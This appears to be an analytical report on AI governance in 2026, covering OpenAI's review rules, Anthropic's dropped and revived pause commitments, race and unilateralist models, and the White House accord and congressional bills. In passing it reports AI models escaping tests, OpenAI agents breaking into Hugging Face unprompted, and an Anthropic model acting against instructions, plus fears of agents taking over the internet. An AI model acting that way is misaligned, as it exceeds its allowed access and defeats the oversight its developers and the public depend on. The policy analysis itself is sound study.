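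The committee is also a poor test of whether non-experts are overconfident, because any non-expert members might defer to its expert members, Kolter and Christiano.

### New review rules and a letter to the committee

OpenAI changed many of its internal rules during the autumn. On September 9, its head of global affairs described clearer rules about when staff should escalate concerns (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The company had also required Astra to pass a test of whether it behaved as intended before more employees could use it. A week later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would investigate and disclose model misbehavior, and it published six cases.

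On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Written arguments would still make misplaced confidence easier to spot, as happened with the false assumption about internet access.

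In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Their letter to the committee, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warns that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They deny leaking information to the press and say they followed the company's norms in their dealings with outside groups. This is their side of a dispute, and people who have just lost their jobs may exaggerate how frightened their former colleagues are.

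If they are right, though, the dismissals could undo some of the benefit of the new escalation rules, because staff who fear for their jobs will use them less. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They also asked it to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could tell the committee what employees are afraid to say.

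The letter also contains some encouraging evidence that at least some technical staff could reach directors. Mikita Balesni had been talking to OpenAI's board members, as well as its executives, about a proposed industry agreement to keep models easy to monitor. But it isn't clear that an employee with an unwelcome warning could have reached the board.

The broadest changes appeared on November 18 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, a model now moves through three stages: research, use by staff and public release. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, which makes oversight possible much earlier than a decision about release. During research, OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop it.

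OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring to cover all internal use in which a frontier model can operate tools. These changes mostly address missing information and slow responses, and do less about independence. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, while the Safety and Security Committee continues to oversee them. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publicly disclose an incident, but the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are OpenAI's own leaders, settles any internal disagreement about whether to publish it.

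## Anthropic's pause commitments and the pressure of competition

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after its models had broken out of tests. Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 and said no incident had prompted the delay. Yet in February it had withdrawn a promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, because it no longer thought stopping alone made sense. Both decisions depended on beliefs about how close its competitors were, and history suggests that such beliefs can be badly wrong. A simple mathematical model shows that even people who judge the dangers correctly may take large risks in a race.

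### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into levels of danger and listed the security and safeguards required at each level. Anthropic promised that if a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, it would stop training more powerful models until the safeguards were adequate, regardless of what other companies did.

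Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and that governments would find it easier to require safeguards that several companies already used. Many competitors published frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues found few firm commitments in them.

Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the third version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, weakened the promise to halt. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic said that under the new version it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

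The change made an overseer's job harder. Under the old policy, a director could ask whether Anthropic had the safeguards required for a certain kind of model. Under the new one, she also needs to know whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, which depends partly on models they have not released. She would have to rely on executives for that information, and they may want to continue development.

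The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He accepted that Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy, and he preferred that it withdraw honestly rather than pretend the policy was working. But he thought the old commitments had made Anthropic safer because the company had treated breaking them as a serious matter. Even a promise that a company can legally abandon gives employees and directors something to cite when they ask for a delay.

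### The delay in November

By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, similar but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

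In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He later thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, and has since begun to do so.

Anthropic had already paused some training after its Mythos 5 model acted in the real world against instructions. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited an open letter for both this pause and OpenAI's. Roon, a popular pseudonymous AI commentator, wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively."

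In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

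Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model in research on making AI more capable. It moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more powerful to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

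Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and was about to use its computing power for later stages of their training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. The transfer of staff is better evidence of a sacrifice, because those employees could otherwise have been working on the next model.

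Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. One day's share price proves little, since investors may have been reacting to something else. But a director who had opposed the delay because she expected the shares to fall would have been wrong, at least that day.

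### Is it better for Anthropic to take part?

On November 18, the day before the flotation, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center mainly accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

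Some of the signers work on AI safety, while others want AI to develop faster. They can agree that Anthropic's actions contradict its warnings without agreeing on what the company should do instead. The statement also appeared 12 days before Amodei announced the delay, so the signers could not have taken the delay into account.

Amodei's defense is that Anthropic makes its competitors safer. He writes that he tells new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to explain this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best when Anthropic is in the lead, though he acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

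Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic's example draws other companies into a race toward superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He adds that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

A comment by RogerDearnaley on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the argument for continuing with a numerical example. In the example, Anthropic believes advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. If Anthropic stops alone, it gives up its chance to secure the better odds.

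But Anthropic might not win. If it had an even chance of winning, continuing would give a 70% chance of a good outcome, because

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%

If Anthropic's participation also made everyone hurry, and this lowered the chance of success by 10 percentage points whoever won, continuing would give a 60% chance, the same as stopping. The decision therefore depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its competitors, and nobody has measured this well.

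Anthropic could also be wrong to think itself the safest developer. Every company can justify staying in the race by claiming to be the safest, but at most one can be right. Any others that believed the claim would be showing overplacement.

Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagrees with him about a pause. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international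 agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

### The Trust and the founders' votes

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should be the overseers most independent of this race. They have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares that lets it appoint a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority.

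The trustees do not approve training runs or releases. If they thought Anthropic was moving too fast, they could appoint different directors, who could replace the chief executive or change the company's rules. This gives the trustees a great deal of power over several years, but very little over a decision due next week. The directors also have legal duties to Anthropic's shareholders, so they could not simply do whatever the trustees wanted.

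In Anthropic's original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without its consent. If the founders hold enough votes after the flotation, they could stop outside investors from weakening the Trust, but the trustees would then depend on the goodwill of people they are supposed to oversee. Amodei is one of the founders, so he may have influence over both the company's decisions and the body meant to check them.

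We don't know how the trustees or the founders' votes affected the decisions of 2026. The previous version of the Responsible Scaling Policy required the board to approve any changes after consulting the Trust. The directors therefore presumably agreed to drop the promise to pause, but the trustees may have supported or opposed the change. On the November delay, Amodei wrote only that "we recently decided" on a higher standard. Shareholders probably didn't vote on the delay, and the trustees may have asked for it, approved it or learned of it afterward. Neither the dropped promise nor the delay is therefore evidence of how well the trustees judge risk.

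### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise risk

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

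The remaining variable is enmity, e, which measures how much a team dislikes losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, each team knows both numbers, and enmity is 1. The weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping its safety to zero, which would give it a score of 1.3. To stay ahead, the stronger team can't choose a safety level above 0.2, the size of its lead. The chance of a disaster is therefore 80%, although the stronger team would have chosen complete safety without a rival.

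Less enmity would help. If the leader chooses safety s and leads by Δ, the other team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It would rather lose if

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

If enmity were halved from 1 to 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could raise its safety to 0.4 without tempting its rival to overtake. The chance of a disaster would then fall from 80% to 60%.

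Now suppose that enmity is again 1, but each team knows only its own capability and that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Each team's best strategy, if its rival uses it too, is to set safety at half its own capability. The rival's score is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a team with capability c that chooses safety s wins with probability c − s. Its expected payoff is (c − s) × s, which is highest when s = c ÷ 2. The team with a capability of 1.5 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.75 and still wins. The chance of a disaster falls from 80% to 25% because neither team knows how close the race is.

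Not knowing the other team's capability does not always make the leader safer. If the weaker team had a capability of 0.3, a leader who knew this would choose complete safety, while one who didn't would still choose a safety level of only 0.75. The table gives the average chance of a disaster when enmity is 1 and both capabilities are random.

| What the two teams know | Capabilities between 0 and 2 | Capabilities between 0 and 1 |
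|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 67% |

More information never makes these races safer on average, and it often makes them more dangerous. Disasters are more likely when competitors are closer in capability, because safety then matters more than skill in deciding who wins.

The teams in this model know exactly how dangerous each choice is and still accept an 80% chance of disaster, because they see losing as just as bad. Correcting an overseer's overconfidence would therefore not be enough if she also thought it unbearable for a particular rival to win.

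Real companies are in a less extreme position. They can sell AI without being first, and a careful company can share its safety research with the others. But Anthropic's policy since February resembles the leader's strategy, because both make safety depend on being ahead. In the model, a leader that had a lead of 0.8 but believed its lead was only 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.2, raising the chance of a disaster from 20% to 80%.

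### The most optimistic laboratory decides

Competition also affects who makes the final decision. Suppose five laboratories are each considering whether to release a dangerous capability, such as a model that can design new pathogens, and a single release would make it available to everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why at least one laboratory is likely to release it even if most of them judge the danger correctly.

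Suppose the release has a true value of −1, so it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory estimates the value with an independent, unbiased error that has a standard deviation of 1, and approves the release if its estimate is above zero. A laboratory has to be too optimistic by more than one standard deviation to approve, which happens 16% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the five approves is

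1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%

The laboratories' errors in this example cancel out on average, so they are not overconfident as a group. But only the optimistic ones approve the release, and they believe on average that its value is about +0.5. Someone who studied only the laboratories that released harmful models would conclude that developers were wildly optimistic.

The table compares ways of making the decision. The last column shows what happens if the true value is +1, meaning the release would be beneficial.

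| Who can release the capability | Chance of a harmful release | Chance of a beneficial release |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory acting alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of the five | 58% | more than 99% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five together, using their average estimate | 1% | 99% |
| Only all five unanimously | less than 1% | 42% |

Averaging works well because it uses everyone's information. Giving each laboratory a veto prevents almost all harmful releases, but the most pessimistic laboratory would also block most beneficial ones.

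A laboratory that can't consult the others can still reduce the risk of a harmful release by demanding stronger evidence. If all five required an estimate above about 0.83, the chance of a harmful release would fall back to 16%. At least one would still approve a beneficial release more than 98% of the time.

Real laboratories use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors are correlated. If they all made exactly the same error, five laboratories would be no more dangerous than one. The curse is also weaker for capabilities that do most of their harm inside the company that develops them. Still, a safety committee that approves a capability other laboratories have chosen to withhold should ask whether it knows something they don't or is merely the most optimistic.

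### The missile gap

A famous case of mistaken competitive urgency began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was well ahead in building intercontinental missiles. By the end of that year, US intelligence thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 of them within a few years. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

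In August 1960, American intelligence agencies made separate forecasts of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have ready by the middle of 1961. The Air Force expected about 200, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the country, a new estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Historians now think the Soviet Union had only about four, while the United States had dozens.

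The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, gave the highest estimate. The estimate may have been sincere, since people who have spent years preparing for a threat may find it easier to believe in. A president who averaged all the forecasts would still have been wrong by more than a hundred missiles. He needed better evidence about the rival, which photographs provided.

Information reduced the reason to hurry in the missile case, but in the race model it tends to give competitors more reason to hurry. The difference comes from what people assumed beforehand. The Americans thought they were behind and learned that they were far ahead. Two companies that each assume they have a comfortable lead could learn that they are nearly tied, which would give both more reason to hurry.

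Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The test took place in August 1949. An overseer should therefore be as willing to doubt a claim that rivals are years behind as a claim that they are about to win.

### How much time does Anthropic's delay buy?

Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This suggests Anthropic is giving up a large part of its lead. But in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

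The effect is small mainly because most of Anthropic's research continues. Its researchers can still improve existing models and find better ways to train AI, then use what they learn when pretraining starts. If the forecast is right, a six-week delay sets back progress toward dangerous capabilities by about 6% of that time, or two and a half days.

This estimate weakens the argument that Anthropic can't wait, at least if the race is about who first develops such capabilities. A delay of 2 or 3 days would hardly matter between companies that are months apart. Anthropic could still lose customers, because delaying training by six weeks may delay sales of the finished model by six weeks. The estimate also weakens any claim that the delay gives the world much more time to prepare. The delay's main benefit would have to come from better security and alignment, which Anthropic has not yet had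 time to demonstrate.

The 14-day wait should achieve more if Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed writing a longer wait of 60 to 90 days into US law. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could use the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

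Four months is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says he would stop the car. He had understood Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to about 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 km/h would be closer.

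All these estimates of delay come from versions of one forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also says he is highly uncertain, and progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, had predicted. But the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for Anthropic's six-week delay to set progress back by close to six weeks. Before a board rejects a pause because it would lose too much progress, it should ask how much progress would stop.

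### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that one company's delay is no substitute for a rule that applies to everyone. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, companies would agree not to pass a series of limits until they had shown their safeguards were adequate.

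OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to measure progress toward such limits. He proposed using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next at point i in a text, then

Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ
Perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of words or pieces. A model that always gave the correct next word a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

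Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, so perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by 14%. The speedup supports Amodei's belief that AI has been improving much faster, though the figures cover only one company and one stage of training.

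Publishing them also told competitors how OpenAI was doing. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged this but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh it. In the race model, such openness could make both companies take more risks, but it would be much less dangerous if they also agreed on a minimum level of safety. In the earlier race between teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, a minimum safety level of 0.5 would let the leader choose 0.7. The chance of a disaster would fall from 80% to 30%, even though each team knew everything about the other.

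Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he argued that loss alone would be a poor limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

Kaplan compared OpenAI's older models to show how misleading loss could be. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the numbers. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and a director who compared the two by loss alone would have worried more about GPT-4.5.

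Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no downside, by training a model in a way that made its loss worse but left its abilities intact. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single such word in the test makes its perplexity infinite, though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but a company might find subtler ones.

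Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

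Pachocki had himself listed the neglect of later training as a problem and proposed using perplexity together with other measurements. The two companies therefore disagree less about the principle than about how much weight to give perplexity. Each would also benefit from a measure that restricted its rival first, which is a reason to let someone else choose the measure.

Larsen and colleagues support even a simple limit on perplexity because it would slow development and could be improved later. But they warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and that these methods could produce a sudden jump in ability if a company broke the agreement or the limit was lifted. They also point out that Pachocki named nobody to judge whether companies were complying. The companies may not be able to settle this themselves, since Amodei wrote in September that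 some coordination between them would be legally difficult without government support.

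## The White House accord and Congress after the 2026 AI incidents

The federal government's main response to the AI incidents of 2026 was a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29. Under it, the companies will check their own models, hire outside auditors and report to their boards. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for a federal regulator, but none had become law. California already had SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risks.

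All of these depend on beliefs about whether companies can police themselves, how soon AI could do serious harm, and how close China is. The politicians behind them stated some of these beliefs very firmly but don't seem to have given probabilities for any. We can compare some of the firm claims with events, but without probabilities we can't score the politicians' calibration.

### Four promises without penalties

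Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. The White House has since listed SpaceX in place of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as two pages long, including a page of signatures.

Each company agreed to set up controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risks they pose in hacking, biology and chemistry. The controls should also keep models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems, and an independent auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls. Both will report to an independent committee of the board, which will make sure the company acts on their reports.

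Some of this would change current practice, since seven of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on involving internal auditors. The controls also apply during training, so they would cover research models that developers don't plan to release, like the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company can still face lawsuits under existing law if its models do damage. OpenAI is defending a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

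### Trump's reasons for self-policing

Trump told reporters that the models are "very complex", so outsiders would find them very hard to examine. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He believed that people would use the models for good, and that when they didn't, "we are going to nab them". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would do this.

The argument from complexity conflicts with the accord, which requires an outside auditor. If outsiders can't make sense of the models, the auditors will fail too. If auditors can make sense of them, so could government inspectors with the same skills and access. Complexity might still be a good reason to begin with auditors whom the companies pay, because the government may not have enough qualified people, but it isn't evidence that the companies understand their own models well enough.

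The evidence on self-policing is mixed. The companies disclosed many of the incidents themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training. But on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had ignored employees' security warnings months before the Hugging Face attack.

The promise to catch wrongdoers makes sense for criminals who misuse a model. It applies less well to the incidents that led to the accord, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test without anyone telling them to. Punishing someone afterward would also do little good if the harm were irreversible.

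Trump sounded certain, but he has admitted to playing down a danger in public before, so his remarks may not match his private estimate of the risk. The chief executives who appeared with him varied in how certain they sounded. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI had "very real risks" and that ways of dealing with them were "still under discussion". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start".

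Huang's claim is the easiest of these to reject, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both given up development time for safety. Speed and safety may be compatible over many years, but a company with a release date can't always have both. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to AI developers, so it would probably lose sales if they slowed down.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do.

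| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is keeping its promises |

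The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December date just by signing a contract. The list also has no date for publishing the auditors' findings or fixing the problems they find. Each company will set its own timetable for the full technical controls. The White House says only that the companies "will aim to have" the board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

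If a company hires its auditor at the end of December, the auditor will have worked for a month or less when the board committee meets. The committee will probably have to judge compliance from what the company's own staff tell it.

The task force and the companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital communications secret. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action that same week to upgrade cryptography standards. The two statements are compatible, because replacing cryptography takes a long time and must start before a threat is widespread. But an overseer who heard only the first would think the work much less urgent than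 one who heard only the second.

### Supporters and critics of the accord

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londoño 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

The best argument for the accord is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have auditors and minimum standards about four months after signing, while Congress has yet to pass a bill. A voluntary agreement is also easier to correct than a law if, for example, the first auditors are checking for the wrong things.

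Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks the only way to reduce AI's harms is through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. He told NPR that the race is causing unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". The accord does little to slow the race, because a company that spends six weeks fixing a flaw its auditor found may still lose customers to one that doesn't.

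Anthropic's broken promise to pause is strong evidence for the critics. The promise was more specific than anything in the accord, and Anthropic dropped it partly because competitors might not pause. But six rivals signed the accord together, so each has less reason to fear that it alone is taking precautions. Whether they keep their promises will depend heavily on how much the auditors can see and whether anyone outside the companies learns what the auditors find.

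### Three bills for a federal regulator

All three bills in Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with support from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan has since revised it without him. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release republished by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

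| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials would judge | Whether to block a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards | Whether to approve each advanced model for release | Whether a model meets federal standards, and how fast AI may safely improve |
| Who would test the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
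| Timing | Incident reports within 72 hours (July version) | Approval before release | Emergency power to halt models almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |

The FRONTIER Act would leave much to officials' judgment. The July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model would contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm thresholds were precise, but "material", like OpenAI's "cannot rule out", could mean very different probabilities, so two officials who agreed about how dangerous a model was could still reach opposite decisions.

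The July version would also have given officials better feedback than most overseers get. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident required no harm, so officials would have learned about near misses as well as disasters. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would have reported annually on whether AI auditors were still independent of the companies.

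The MONITOR Act would bar companies from releasing an advanced model until officials approved it, the reverse of the rule for OpenAI's safety committee. This would be safer when officials were unsure, but it could delay harmless or useful models. Hashim and colleagues write that this system would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If so, the administration is less hands-off than the president's praise of self-policing suggests.

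Under the SAFE AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Officials would face the hard question of how fast AI can safely improve, though they would not have to predict its actual pace. OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about how to measure the speed of improvement.

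If the bill became law in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until July 2028. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that dangerous AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the danger could arrive almost a year before most of the safeguards. During that gap, the commerce secretary, a political appointee, could halt models in an emergency but might have few federal standards and evaluators to guide the decision, so an overconfident secretary could do the most damage then.

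Some of that delay may be necessary, because the quality of the tests depends on the people who run them. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that required CAISI to test models before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time. The institute concluded that such a rule would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. It added that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided the government can hire people whom AI companies also want.

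Legislators also get expertise from AI companies. In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim favors strong regulation, and Anthropic may have thought a modest bill was more likely to pass. But a legislator with no technical staff would find it hard to judge whether the bill was a practical compromise or created a loophole.

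### What the sponsors believed and how sure they sounded

The table lists some of the beliefs that these measures depend on. Obernolte's statement comes from Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte's office published the statement by Representative Scott Peters, who supports the July bill.

| Measure | Belief | Who expressed it | Expressed certainty |
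|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies can police themselves | Trump | High, with no stated doubts |
| FRONTIER Act | The US leads in AI, and time to regulate it is running out | Obernolte and Peters | High: the window "is closing" |
| MONITOR Act | AI is moving faster than expected, and self-regulation won't work | Schiff | High, though he says he is "far from an expert" |
| SAFE AI Act | Companies shouldn't be the only ones testing their models, and AI could improve too fast | Implied by the bill's provisions | Not stated |
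| SB 53 | Companies have much of the expertise, but governments need to verify what they say | Researchers who support the approach | Openly uncertain about how AI will develop |

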